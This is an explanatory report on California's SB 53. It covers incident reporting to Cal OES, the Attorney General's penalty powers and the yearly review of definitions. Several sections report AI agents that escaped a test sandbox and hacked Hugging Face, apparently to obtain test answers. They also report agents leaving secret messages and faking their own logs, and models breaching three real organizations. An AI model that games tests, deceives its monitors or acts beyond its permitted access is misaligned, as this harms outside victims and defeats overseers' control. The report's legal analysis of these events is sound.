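# How California Divides the Administration of SB 53 Between the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General

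## What SB 53 requires and which state offices administer it

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The companies must publish how they guard against catastrophes, report certain serious incidents to the state, and leave employees free to warn of dangers. The law does not require a licence to build or release a model, and it sets no technical standards for models.

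Two existing state offices do most of the work of administering SB 53. Companies send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters. Only the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, can sue a company for civil penalties.

### Where the law came from

State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, passed the Legislature in 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not rest on enough evidence about where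 the technology was heading. But he also wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted.

Newsom then asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare a study, published on 17 June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report took no position on any bill, but it recommended more disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful events. It added that existing regulators might be able to handle the problems such reports uncovered. Wiener's SB 53 turned part of this advice into law. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis dated 11 September (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), lists the provisions cut late in the process, including a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom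 signed the amended bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which became Chapter 138 of that year's statutes.

### Which companies and which risks

The statute's definitions, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, build on one another. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to perform 10^26 operations.

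A frontier developer is a person, in practice a company, that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Computing power that the company intends to use counts along with what it has already used, so a company can qualify during training. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue from all lines of business in the preceding calendar year.

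Business groups attacked the revenue test before the final vote. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that small firms can build risky models too, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. They could also quote the Governor's own experts, who had called generic thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape." SB 53 meets this objection only halfway. A company with less revenue still owes some duties if it passes the computing threshold, but a company below the computing threshold owes none, whatever its revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, gave DeepSeek as their example here as well. Its latest models at the time fell under 10^26 operations, although tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them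 far easier to hijack than comparable American models. (Singer was also a lead writer of the California report.)

SB 53 is harder to apply when a company fine-tunes an open model, which means taking a model whose trained parameters are available to everybody and training it further for its own customers. It is unclear whether the computing power used to train the original model counts toward the company's total. Lawfare, a legal publication, used Airbnb's use of the Qwen models as an illustration. If the original computing counts, a travel company might become a frontier developer, but if it does not, firms that build products on open models could offer something close to the frontier without being covered by the law. The text gives each reading some support. The definition of a frontier model includes "the original training run" without specifying whose, while the definition of a frontier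 developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The second definition seems the better guide because it determines who owes the duties, and on that reading the law would not cover Airbnb.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

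- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Either measure of harm can apply to any item on the list. The harm must come from a "single incident," so separate small harms cannot be added together to reach the threshold. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion and still not qualify. The Legislature also excluded risks from information that is already public in a similar form, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

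### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must write and publish a frontier AI framework, which the statute defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks." The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), and the risks of using models inside the company.

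The company chooses what to put under each heading, and the law then requires it to follow the document. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That section does not forbid a change that weakens the framework, provided the company publishes it and gives its reasons. This discretion is probably the clearest difference from SB 1047, which would have given a state board a role in setting the standards.

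Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can put all this in the system card or model card it already publishes. It may redact trade secrets and security-related material, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

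Other information goes to the state but not the public. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which frontier developers must report to Cal OES, normally within 15 days of discovery. The statute applies this duty to all frontier developers, although Singer and Phillips-Robins describe it as a duty of large developers. Large developers must also send Cal OES an internal-use summary, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule and informs Cal OES in writing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified them on the grounds that the most serious risks may appear well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models.

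SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement does not violate the ban if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

The employee protections are in a different code, the Labor Code, and apply to covered employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop a covered employee from disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, or punish the employee for doing so, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the information shows a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Large developers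 must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The whistleblower provisions cover more models than the rest of the law. Their definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models in general, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can report a danger from a model below the computing threshold. But late amendments removed contractors, so the provisions do not protect an outside specialist hired to attack the company's model and find weaknesses, even if that person knows more about the danger than anyone on staff. Employees who are not covered keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

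### Which office does what

| Office | What kind of body it is | Its work under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | State emergency agency; the Governor appoints its director | Receives and reviews incident reports; receives internal-use summaries; reports each year on incidents; may designate federal rules that developers can follow for incident reporting |
| Attorney General | Chief law officer of the state; voters elect the holder | Sues large frontier developers for civil penalties; receives disclosures from covered employees and reports on them each year |
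| Department of Technology | Department within the Government Operations Agency that approves and oversees state technology projects | Reviews three definitions each year and recommends changes to the Legislature |

In practice, Cal OES administers its share of SB 53 through a specialist unit. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and members of the public can also report incidents there. The statute requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit. It requires a confidential channel for the summaries and strict limits on who sees them, but does not expressly require Cal OES to review the summaries.

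The two main offices also answer to different people. The director of Cal OES serves in the Governor's administration, while voters elect the Attorney General separately.

No single regulator administers SB 53, and the law creates no new agency. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the Government Operations Agency, independent of the Department of Technology, according to the bill digest on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. SB 53 does provide for one new body, a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but it has no authority over developers. The consortium needs separate funding before it can start and dissolves when it delivers its report. SB 53 also overrides city and county rules from 2025 onward that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

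Dividing the work among existing offices leaves some tasks unassigned. For example, developers post their frontier AI frameworks on their own websites, but the statute doesn't assign any office to read them. The Attorney General can sue a large developer over a deficient framework, but someone has to notice the deficiency first. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, told the news organization CalMatters in December 2025 that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies responsible for enforcing it and the resources they get. SB 53 itself appropriates no money for enforcement.

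### The yearly review of definitions

The Department of Technology has the smallest role, but its advice could affect which developers the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, it must advise the Legislature on whether and how to redefine "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact in another bill, although Lawfare's discussion of the fine-tuning problem says the department can update the definition itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the September 2025 amendments removed that power.

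The review matters because, as training becomes more efficient, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may come to pose the risks that the Legislature had in mind. The Assembly committee expected that the department could propose criteria based on what a model can do. Yet the statute directs the department to favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. These instructions are a reason to keep some version of the present threshold, because a company can plan how much computing it will use but learns much of what a model can do only by training and testing it. Where a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

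The California Department of Technology must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page offered a form for comments and limited the review to those received before 1 June 2026. The state's register of agency reports, under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026, about four months before the first deadline. The yearly review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

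## Reporting a critical safety incident to Cal OES

Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. The requirement is fairly clear, but the California Legislature defined "critical safety incident" narrowly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a Cal OES official told legislators that the event fell below the reporting threshold.

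### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The statute lists four kinds of event, and any one of them triggers the duty to report.

The first type of incident on the list occurs when someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them, or copies them out of the developer's systems, and death or bodily injury results. One injured person is enough, even if the injury is not serious. Property damage does not count, however large.

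The next type of incident is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." The definition of catastrophic risk includes the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, so the phrase most naturally means that harm on that scale must have happened. An attack that could have killed hundreds but injured ten is harder to classify. The danger became real in a sense, but the definition measures the risk by the size of the harm, and ten injuries are well below the threshold.

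The statute also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury." A single injury is again enough. The Legislature did not define loss of control or specify whether the developer or the user must have lost it. A loss of control that caused $900 million in damage but injured no one would not qualify under this provision, and it would also fall below the $1 billion threshold.

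Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm at all, but it has five conditions:

- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques;
- it uses them against its own developer, so deceiving a user or an outside company is not enough;
- the deception serves to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior";
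- the manner of it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk."

News reports tend to leave out incidents of deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* both describe the reporting duty as limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. For most companies in most years, deception may be the only kind of incident with any practical chance of triggering the duty.

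An earlier version of the bill had a much broader definition, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis dated 16 July 2025.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or modification or copying of, model weights | Reportable without any harm | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
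| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Same, but it must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

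Only the change to the casualty figure broadened the reporting requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September that lawmakers had addressed the opposition's concerns by limiting some categories to actual harm.

Part of the earlier wording remains in the whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code, where theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in damage to or loss of property. That definition only helps determine which employees qualify for protection, and does not require a company to report anything to Cal OES.

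### What a report contains and when it is due

A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A company could probably fit all this on one page. The item about internal use is the most informative because it can alert the state to problems with a model that hasn't been released to the public.

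The statute gives the developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The committee's September summary instead counts the 15 days from the incident itself, which can be months earlier. If thieves copied a model's weights in January and somebody used them to injure a person in June, the theft would become a critical safety incident only when the injury happened, and the 15 days could not begin before the developer discovered the incident.

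The Legislature did not define "discovering," so it is unclear whether the reporting period begins when a developer first suspects an incident or only once it confirms one. A developer may know for weeks that something odd has happened before it knows that the event meets every condition. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report." This makes it easier to file early with incomplete facts, but "may" means this section does not require the developer to send the state what it learns later.

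Developers may also report incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold. SB 53 encourages this but does not require it.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through a mechanism that calls for the same four items. The Governor's expert group had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users to gather the most evidence. Outsiders will struggle to explain why an event qualifies, because that often depends on what happened inside the company. The most useful outside reports may come from victims. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

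### Imminent danger

If a developer learns that a critical safety incident carries "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury," it faces a shorter deadline and must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority. That can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Depending on the nature of the incident, it might be a police force or the FBI, and it need not be Cal OES.

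Some summaries misstate who must receive the urgent notice. Singer and Phillips-Robins, for example, wrote that developers must notify Cal OES immediately. The Assembly committee explained that the urgent notice goes elsewhere because law enforcement can respond quickly in ways that Cal OES may not be able to. It added that the company would still have to send Cal OES the ordinary report within 15 days.

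The 24-hour rule has a gap, however, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and apart from deception, an event becomes one only after someone has suffered harm. Suppose a developer learns that thieves have taken its model's weights and plan to use them in an attack next week. Nobody has been hurt yet, so on a strict reading the 24-hour duty does not apply. The same reading would exclude the committee's own example, a developer detecting that its model helped to develop a bioweapon, if nobody had released the weapon. A court might read the rule more broadly, because SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. A company in that position would also have good reason to call the police anyway.

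### Internal-use summaries

Large frontier developers must send Cal OES summaries of their internal-use risk assessments even if no incident has occurred. The default is every three months, but a company can choose "another reasonable schedule". The statute does not define "reasonable" or expressly allow Cal OES to reject the company's choice. The July 2025 draft would have required companies to publish these assessments on their websites, but the enacted law requires a confidential summary instead.

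The duty extends to "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarize. The company cannot ignore this risk, because its frontier AI framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risk, and it must follow the framework. But it largely decides how often and how closely to assess the risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that if a law makes an assessment trigger the reporting duty but sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has an incentive to assess less.

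Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect "any reports related to internal use of frontier models" from unauthorized access and to let only staff with a specific need to know see them. That category is broad enough to include both the regular summaries and an incident report in which the developer says the incident arose from internal use.

### The portal and the cybersecurity center

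Cal OES runs the online portal for both kinds of document through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES does not give a count of submissions on its pages about the portal. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

The center long predates SB 53. Its founding statute, available in the online legal library Counsel Stack, gives it the primary mission of reducing cyber incidents that could damage California's economy, critical infrastructure or computer networks. Cal OES leads the center, and its members include the Highway Patrol, the state's Military Department, the FBI, the US Department of Homeland Security and the Attorney General's office.

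Most of the center's work has nothing to do with frontier developers. According to Cal OES, the center responds to cyberattacks, examines compromised computers and malicious software, collects threat intelligence, and alerts governments and businesses. It also checks public bodies' networks for weaknesses. By 1 January 2027 it must write a guide to sharing information about AI-related cyber threats. The guide must include mandatory sharing by the state's AI contractors and may include voluntary sharing by others. Newsom added an AI Cyber Defense Program to the center on the day of the August hearing, according to *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (California Governor's Office, 2026). The program will use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents.

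This background suits some SB 53 reports better than others. Staff who investigate network intrusions should be able to understand a report of stolen weights or an attack by an AI agent. It is less clear whether they could judge if a model had deceived its developer, or how much a laboratory incident had increased the risk of a biological attack. The center's list of services does not include testing AI models.

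### What "shall review" requires

Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from frontier developers and "may review" those from the public. It must therefore read every developer's report but can ignore reports from the public. "Shall review" does not set a deadline or require Cal OES to make a written finding, reply to the company, or take any action afterwards.

Cal OES can ask a company for more information, but SB 53 gives it no express power to compel an answer, inspect the company's systems, order a remedy or impose a fine. It may pass incident reports to other parts of government. The section lets it make regulations only to designate federal reporting rules, so it has no express power to add a fifth item to the form or define "loss of control" by regulation.

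The developer's first judgement is unusually important. If the company decides that an event does not qualify, it sends nothing, so Cal OES has no report to review and may never learn that the event might have qualified.

### Stolen weights with no injury

If a developer discovers that an outsider has copied its frontier model's weights, but nobody has been hurt, the enacted law does not require a report because its provision on weights requires death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft would have made the theft reportable.

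The other provisions do not cover the theft either. The developer has arguably lost control of the model, but no one has been injured. The deception provision does not apply because a human thief, not the model, defeated the company's security. The theft does not qualify as catastrophic harm because that harm must come from an incident in which the model itself does something on the statutory list, and here the model has done nothing. This is true even though the statute's definition of property includes intangible property and the weights of a leading model might be worth more than $1 billion.

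The answer might change if a model copied out its own weights. The model would then have evaded its developer's control, which is on the list, and the company could face a dispute over whether copying an asset counts as "damage to, or loss of" it. If the model had hidden the copying from its developer, the deception provision would be the more promising basis for a report.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

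OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

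Three of the four provisions are easy to rule out. Published accounts do not describe any interference with model weights that injured someone. The harm fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Many observers called the event a loss of control, but it caused no physical injury. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, disputed the loss-of-control label, saying the system had pursued a task it was directed to do, with a faulty measure of success.

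That leaves deception, which is a closer case. When Arnold and Llerena examined the incident in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. More evidence came out in late August. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs that a developer uses to monitor its agents looks like a deceptive technique against that monitoring.

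The exclusion for evaluations is also narrower than some coverage suggests. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" most naturally refers to the words just before it, which are about deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking inside a controlled environment. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion arguably did not apply, since the test did not appear to be meant to involve an attack on a real company.

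A different test illustrates the exclusion. KQED describes an Anthropic researcher challenging an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. If a model used deception to subvert its confinement in response to that challenge, the exclusion would apply because the evaluation was designed to elicit that behavior. Mythos then went further and reached the wider internet, and it is much less clear that the exclusion would cover that.

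The remaining condition is that the incident demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy, because the incident involved limited financial harm and no injury, and fell far short of the mass harm in the definition. But the statute refers to what the behaviour "demonstrates", which can include a danger that has not yet caused much damage. The agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human direction, both of which the statute lists as ways a model can cause a catastrophe. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the event a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can now do. The statute sets no baseline for "increased", so reasonable readers could disagree about whether the incident meets this condition.

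Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the 10 August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The outlet does not report which condition he thought was missing. He spoke before METR's findings came out. Because the duty to report depends on what the developer has discovered, those findings matter only to the extent that OpenAI already knew the same facts. If OpenAI knew enough by 21 July, its 15 days to report ended on 5 August.

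OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account of that statement does not mention a report under SB 53. The Attorney General sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026 for public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on whether the incident was reportable to Cal OES.

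### The Anthropic tests

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mission Local concluded that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, but it did not quote Anthropic or a state official on the point.

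It is probably right. The reported harm was unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. There were no deaths or injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage, which rules out the provisions on weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control. A misconfigured test also probably does not involve a loss of control, because the model may be following its instructions while the mistake lies in the targets it can reach.

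Deception is harder to establish here than at OpenAI because a model that attacks a real target after someone set up the test badly has not necessarily hidden anything from its developer. Without deception, there is no need to ask what the evaluation was designed to elicit. If Anthropic's records showed that a model had concealed its actions, the analysis would be more like the one for Hugging Face.

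Three organizations suffered real intrusions, but the state's right to hear about them depends on how the model behaved towards Anthropic, which is odd from the victims' point of view.

### How high the threshold should be

Critics argue that the threshold requires knowledge that a report is supposed to provide. Arnold and Llerena note that a company or agency often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows greater danger, until someone has investigated. The harm-based provisions have the opposite problem, since the government will usually already know if dozens of people have died. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, and would base the wider duty on whether an event reveals something new about dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards.

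The industry's voluntary disclosures are a weak substitute. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research to an 18-day period, although the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effectively the company had responded. In announcing his suit, Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from one side in a lawsuit, but if it is even roughly right, the state could learn a lot from incidents below the current threshold.

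OpenAI also publicly asked for a stronger law in August, according to Fortune (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request may be sincere, though extra paperwork would also burden a large company less than a smaller rival.

Singer and Phillips-Robins observed that the narrow definition reduces the burden on companies, but warned that it might also deprive governments of information they need to prevent later harm. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." This high threshold is reasonable because Cal OES must review every incident report a developer submits, and could overlook the few important ones among many minor security events. A duty to report every suspicious result might also discourage companies from testing their models as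 aggressively as they should.

These are good arguments against reporting everything, but they are less persuasive against reporting the theft of a frontier model or an AI agent's break-in at another company, especially when the report has four short items. To answer the objection that reporting is burdensome, Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief initial notice, followed by a fuller account after the company has dealt with the incident.

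With a lower threshold alone, the state would not learn much more about each event. If OpenAI had filed a report on the Hugging Face breach, it would not have had to say how long it took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, or how securely it had built the sandbox. To get those answers, the state would need a more detailed form or the power to investigate. Arnold and Llerena recommend both rulemaking authority and investigative powers.

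Changing the definition of a critical safety incident requires a new statute. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition. In September 2026 Newsom ordered Cal OES and another state agency to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

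## Civil penalties that only the Attorney General can seek

Cal OES cannot fine a company for failing to report a critical safety incident, so any penalty has to come from a lawsuit by the Attorney General. Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. As of 17 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced any suit or settlement over these penalties, although he had sued OpenAI under older laws.

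### The four violations

The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a "compliant document" that SB 53 requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits;
- fails to report an incident as section 22757.13 requires;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The required documents include the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. A company can publish a document and still break the law, for example if its framework leaves out how it secures its model weights. A document that covers each required topic in little detail is harder to penalize. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each topic, and a single vague sentence about outside assessors arguably meets that requirement for that topic. The California Assembly Committee on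 Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures.

The penalty for failing to report an incident probably covers the urgent 24-hour notice as well as the ordinary report to Cal OES. A company could argue otherwise, because the Legislature used the word "disclose" for the urgent notice and "report" for the ordinary one. But both duties are in section 22757.13, and a court that construes SB 53 liberally is unlikely to excuse a company that never warned the police of an imminent danger.

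SB 53's good-faith defence applies only to false or misleading statements. A company that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it has still committed a violation, though its good faith might reduce the penalty.

Because the company writes its own framework, it has a reason to avoid precise promises. A promise of "appropriate testing," for example, gives the Attorney General nothing definite to check, unlike a commitment to run a named test before every release. The requirement for a compliant framework limits this strategy only if a court is willing to find a description too vague to comply.

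### The million-dollar ceiling

The penalty amount depends on "the severity of the violation." The Legislature did not set a minimum or list the factors that make a violation severe. A judge might consider how dangerous the conduct was, how long it lasted and whether the company acted deliberately.

The Legislature also left open how to count violations. Suppose a company releases a model without the safeguards its framework requires and keeps it on the market for 90 days. If this is one violation, the maximum penalty is $1 million, but if each day counts separately, it is $90 million. Treating this as one violation seems more natural because section 22757.15 does not mention daily penalties. A company that fails to submit three internal-use summaries has a weaker argument for a single penalty, since each summary is a separate document.

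An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million. The committee listed the cut to $1 million among the changes lawmakers made to address the opposition's concerns. For a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and the share is much smaller for the biggest companies. A penalty of this size probably would not persuade a company to delay an important release. The company may worry more about the publicity and the internal documents that a lawsuit could reveal.

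Section 22757.15 provides only for a payment and does not expressly let a court order the company to publish a missing report, restore a safeguard or withdraw a model. The Attorney General would probably need to rely on another law to get such an order.

### Frontier developers that face no penalty

Under the text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties in section 22757.15 apply only to large developers. Smaller developers therefore have several duties that carry no penalty.

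| Duty | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Required, with a penalty | Not required |
| Send internal-use summaries to Cal OES | Required, with a penalty | Not required |
| Publish transparency reports | Required, with a penalty | Shorter report required, no penalty |
| Report critical safety incidents | Required, with a penalty | Required, no penalty |
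| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Required, with a penalty | Required, no penalty |

The companies in the last column may be large by measures other than revenue. The test is gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and still face no penalty because it had few sales. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until 2028. The revenue of affiliates counts too, so a big company cannot avoid the classification by training its models in a subsidiary.

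Late amendments made this gap wider by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The Attorney General may be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law against companies that section 22757.15 leaves out. The law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice. The Attorney General often uses it alongside a more specific law. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, for example, Attorney General Bonta and the San Francisco City Attorney sued the alleged distributors of computer code for 3D-printed guns under both the Civil Code and the Unfair Competition Law. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident could face a similar claim based on SB 53.

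An unfair competition claim by the Attorney General against a smaller developer that fails to report looks sound, though it appears untested. The company would object, with some force, that the Legislature deliberately exempted it from penalties and that the Attorney General should not be able to bring them back through another law. But SB 53 expressly preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law." In *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that a business can rely on another statute to escape an unfair competition claim only if that statute bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct. SB 53 does neither here, because it requires smaller developers to report and merely omits the penalty.

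Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law would be small. The usual maximum is $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But the Unfair Competition Law also allows a court to issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. An injunction may be more useful than a penalty against a developer that refuses to file a report.

An unfair competition claim could also weaken the Attorney General's exclusive role. The word "only" in section 22757.15 applies to "a civil penalty described in this section," which does not include a penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. The gun-code case shows that a city attorney can join a suit under that law. SB 53's override of local rules should not prevent such a suit, because the city attorney would be suing under a state statute.

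### How the Attorney General can learn of a violation

Anyone can detect some violations by reading a company's website, where they can see that a framework is missing or compare a published framework's promises with the safety report for a new model. But the public cannot tell whether a company has sent Cal OES its internal-use summaries or reported an incident, so the Attorney General must learn of those failures from someone in government or inside the company.

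Anyone can send Attorney General Bonta a complaint. His office has asked people with information about AI-related cybersecurity incidents to come forward, but it needs enough expertise to judge what they send. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which relays a Reuters interview with Bonta, reports that his office is strengthening its in-house expertise through a program on AI oversight, accountability and regulation.

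The Attorney General can also demand information before filing a suit. At the end of September 2026, Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI as part of an inquiry that covered the Hugging Face break-in and other cybersecurity incidents. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), does not mention SB 53 or name the statute behind the subpoena. The likely basis is Government Code section 11180 and the sections after it, which let the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General as head of the Department of Justice, investigate suspected violations of law and subpoena witnesses and documents. This power does not depend on SB 53, so he could also use it to investigate a smaller frontier developer.

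An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta later complained that it had provided very little. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his allegation that the company sent "self-serving blog posts," other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company can answer a subpoena narrowly, and the Attorney General must then negotiate or ask a court to enforce it.

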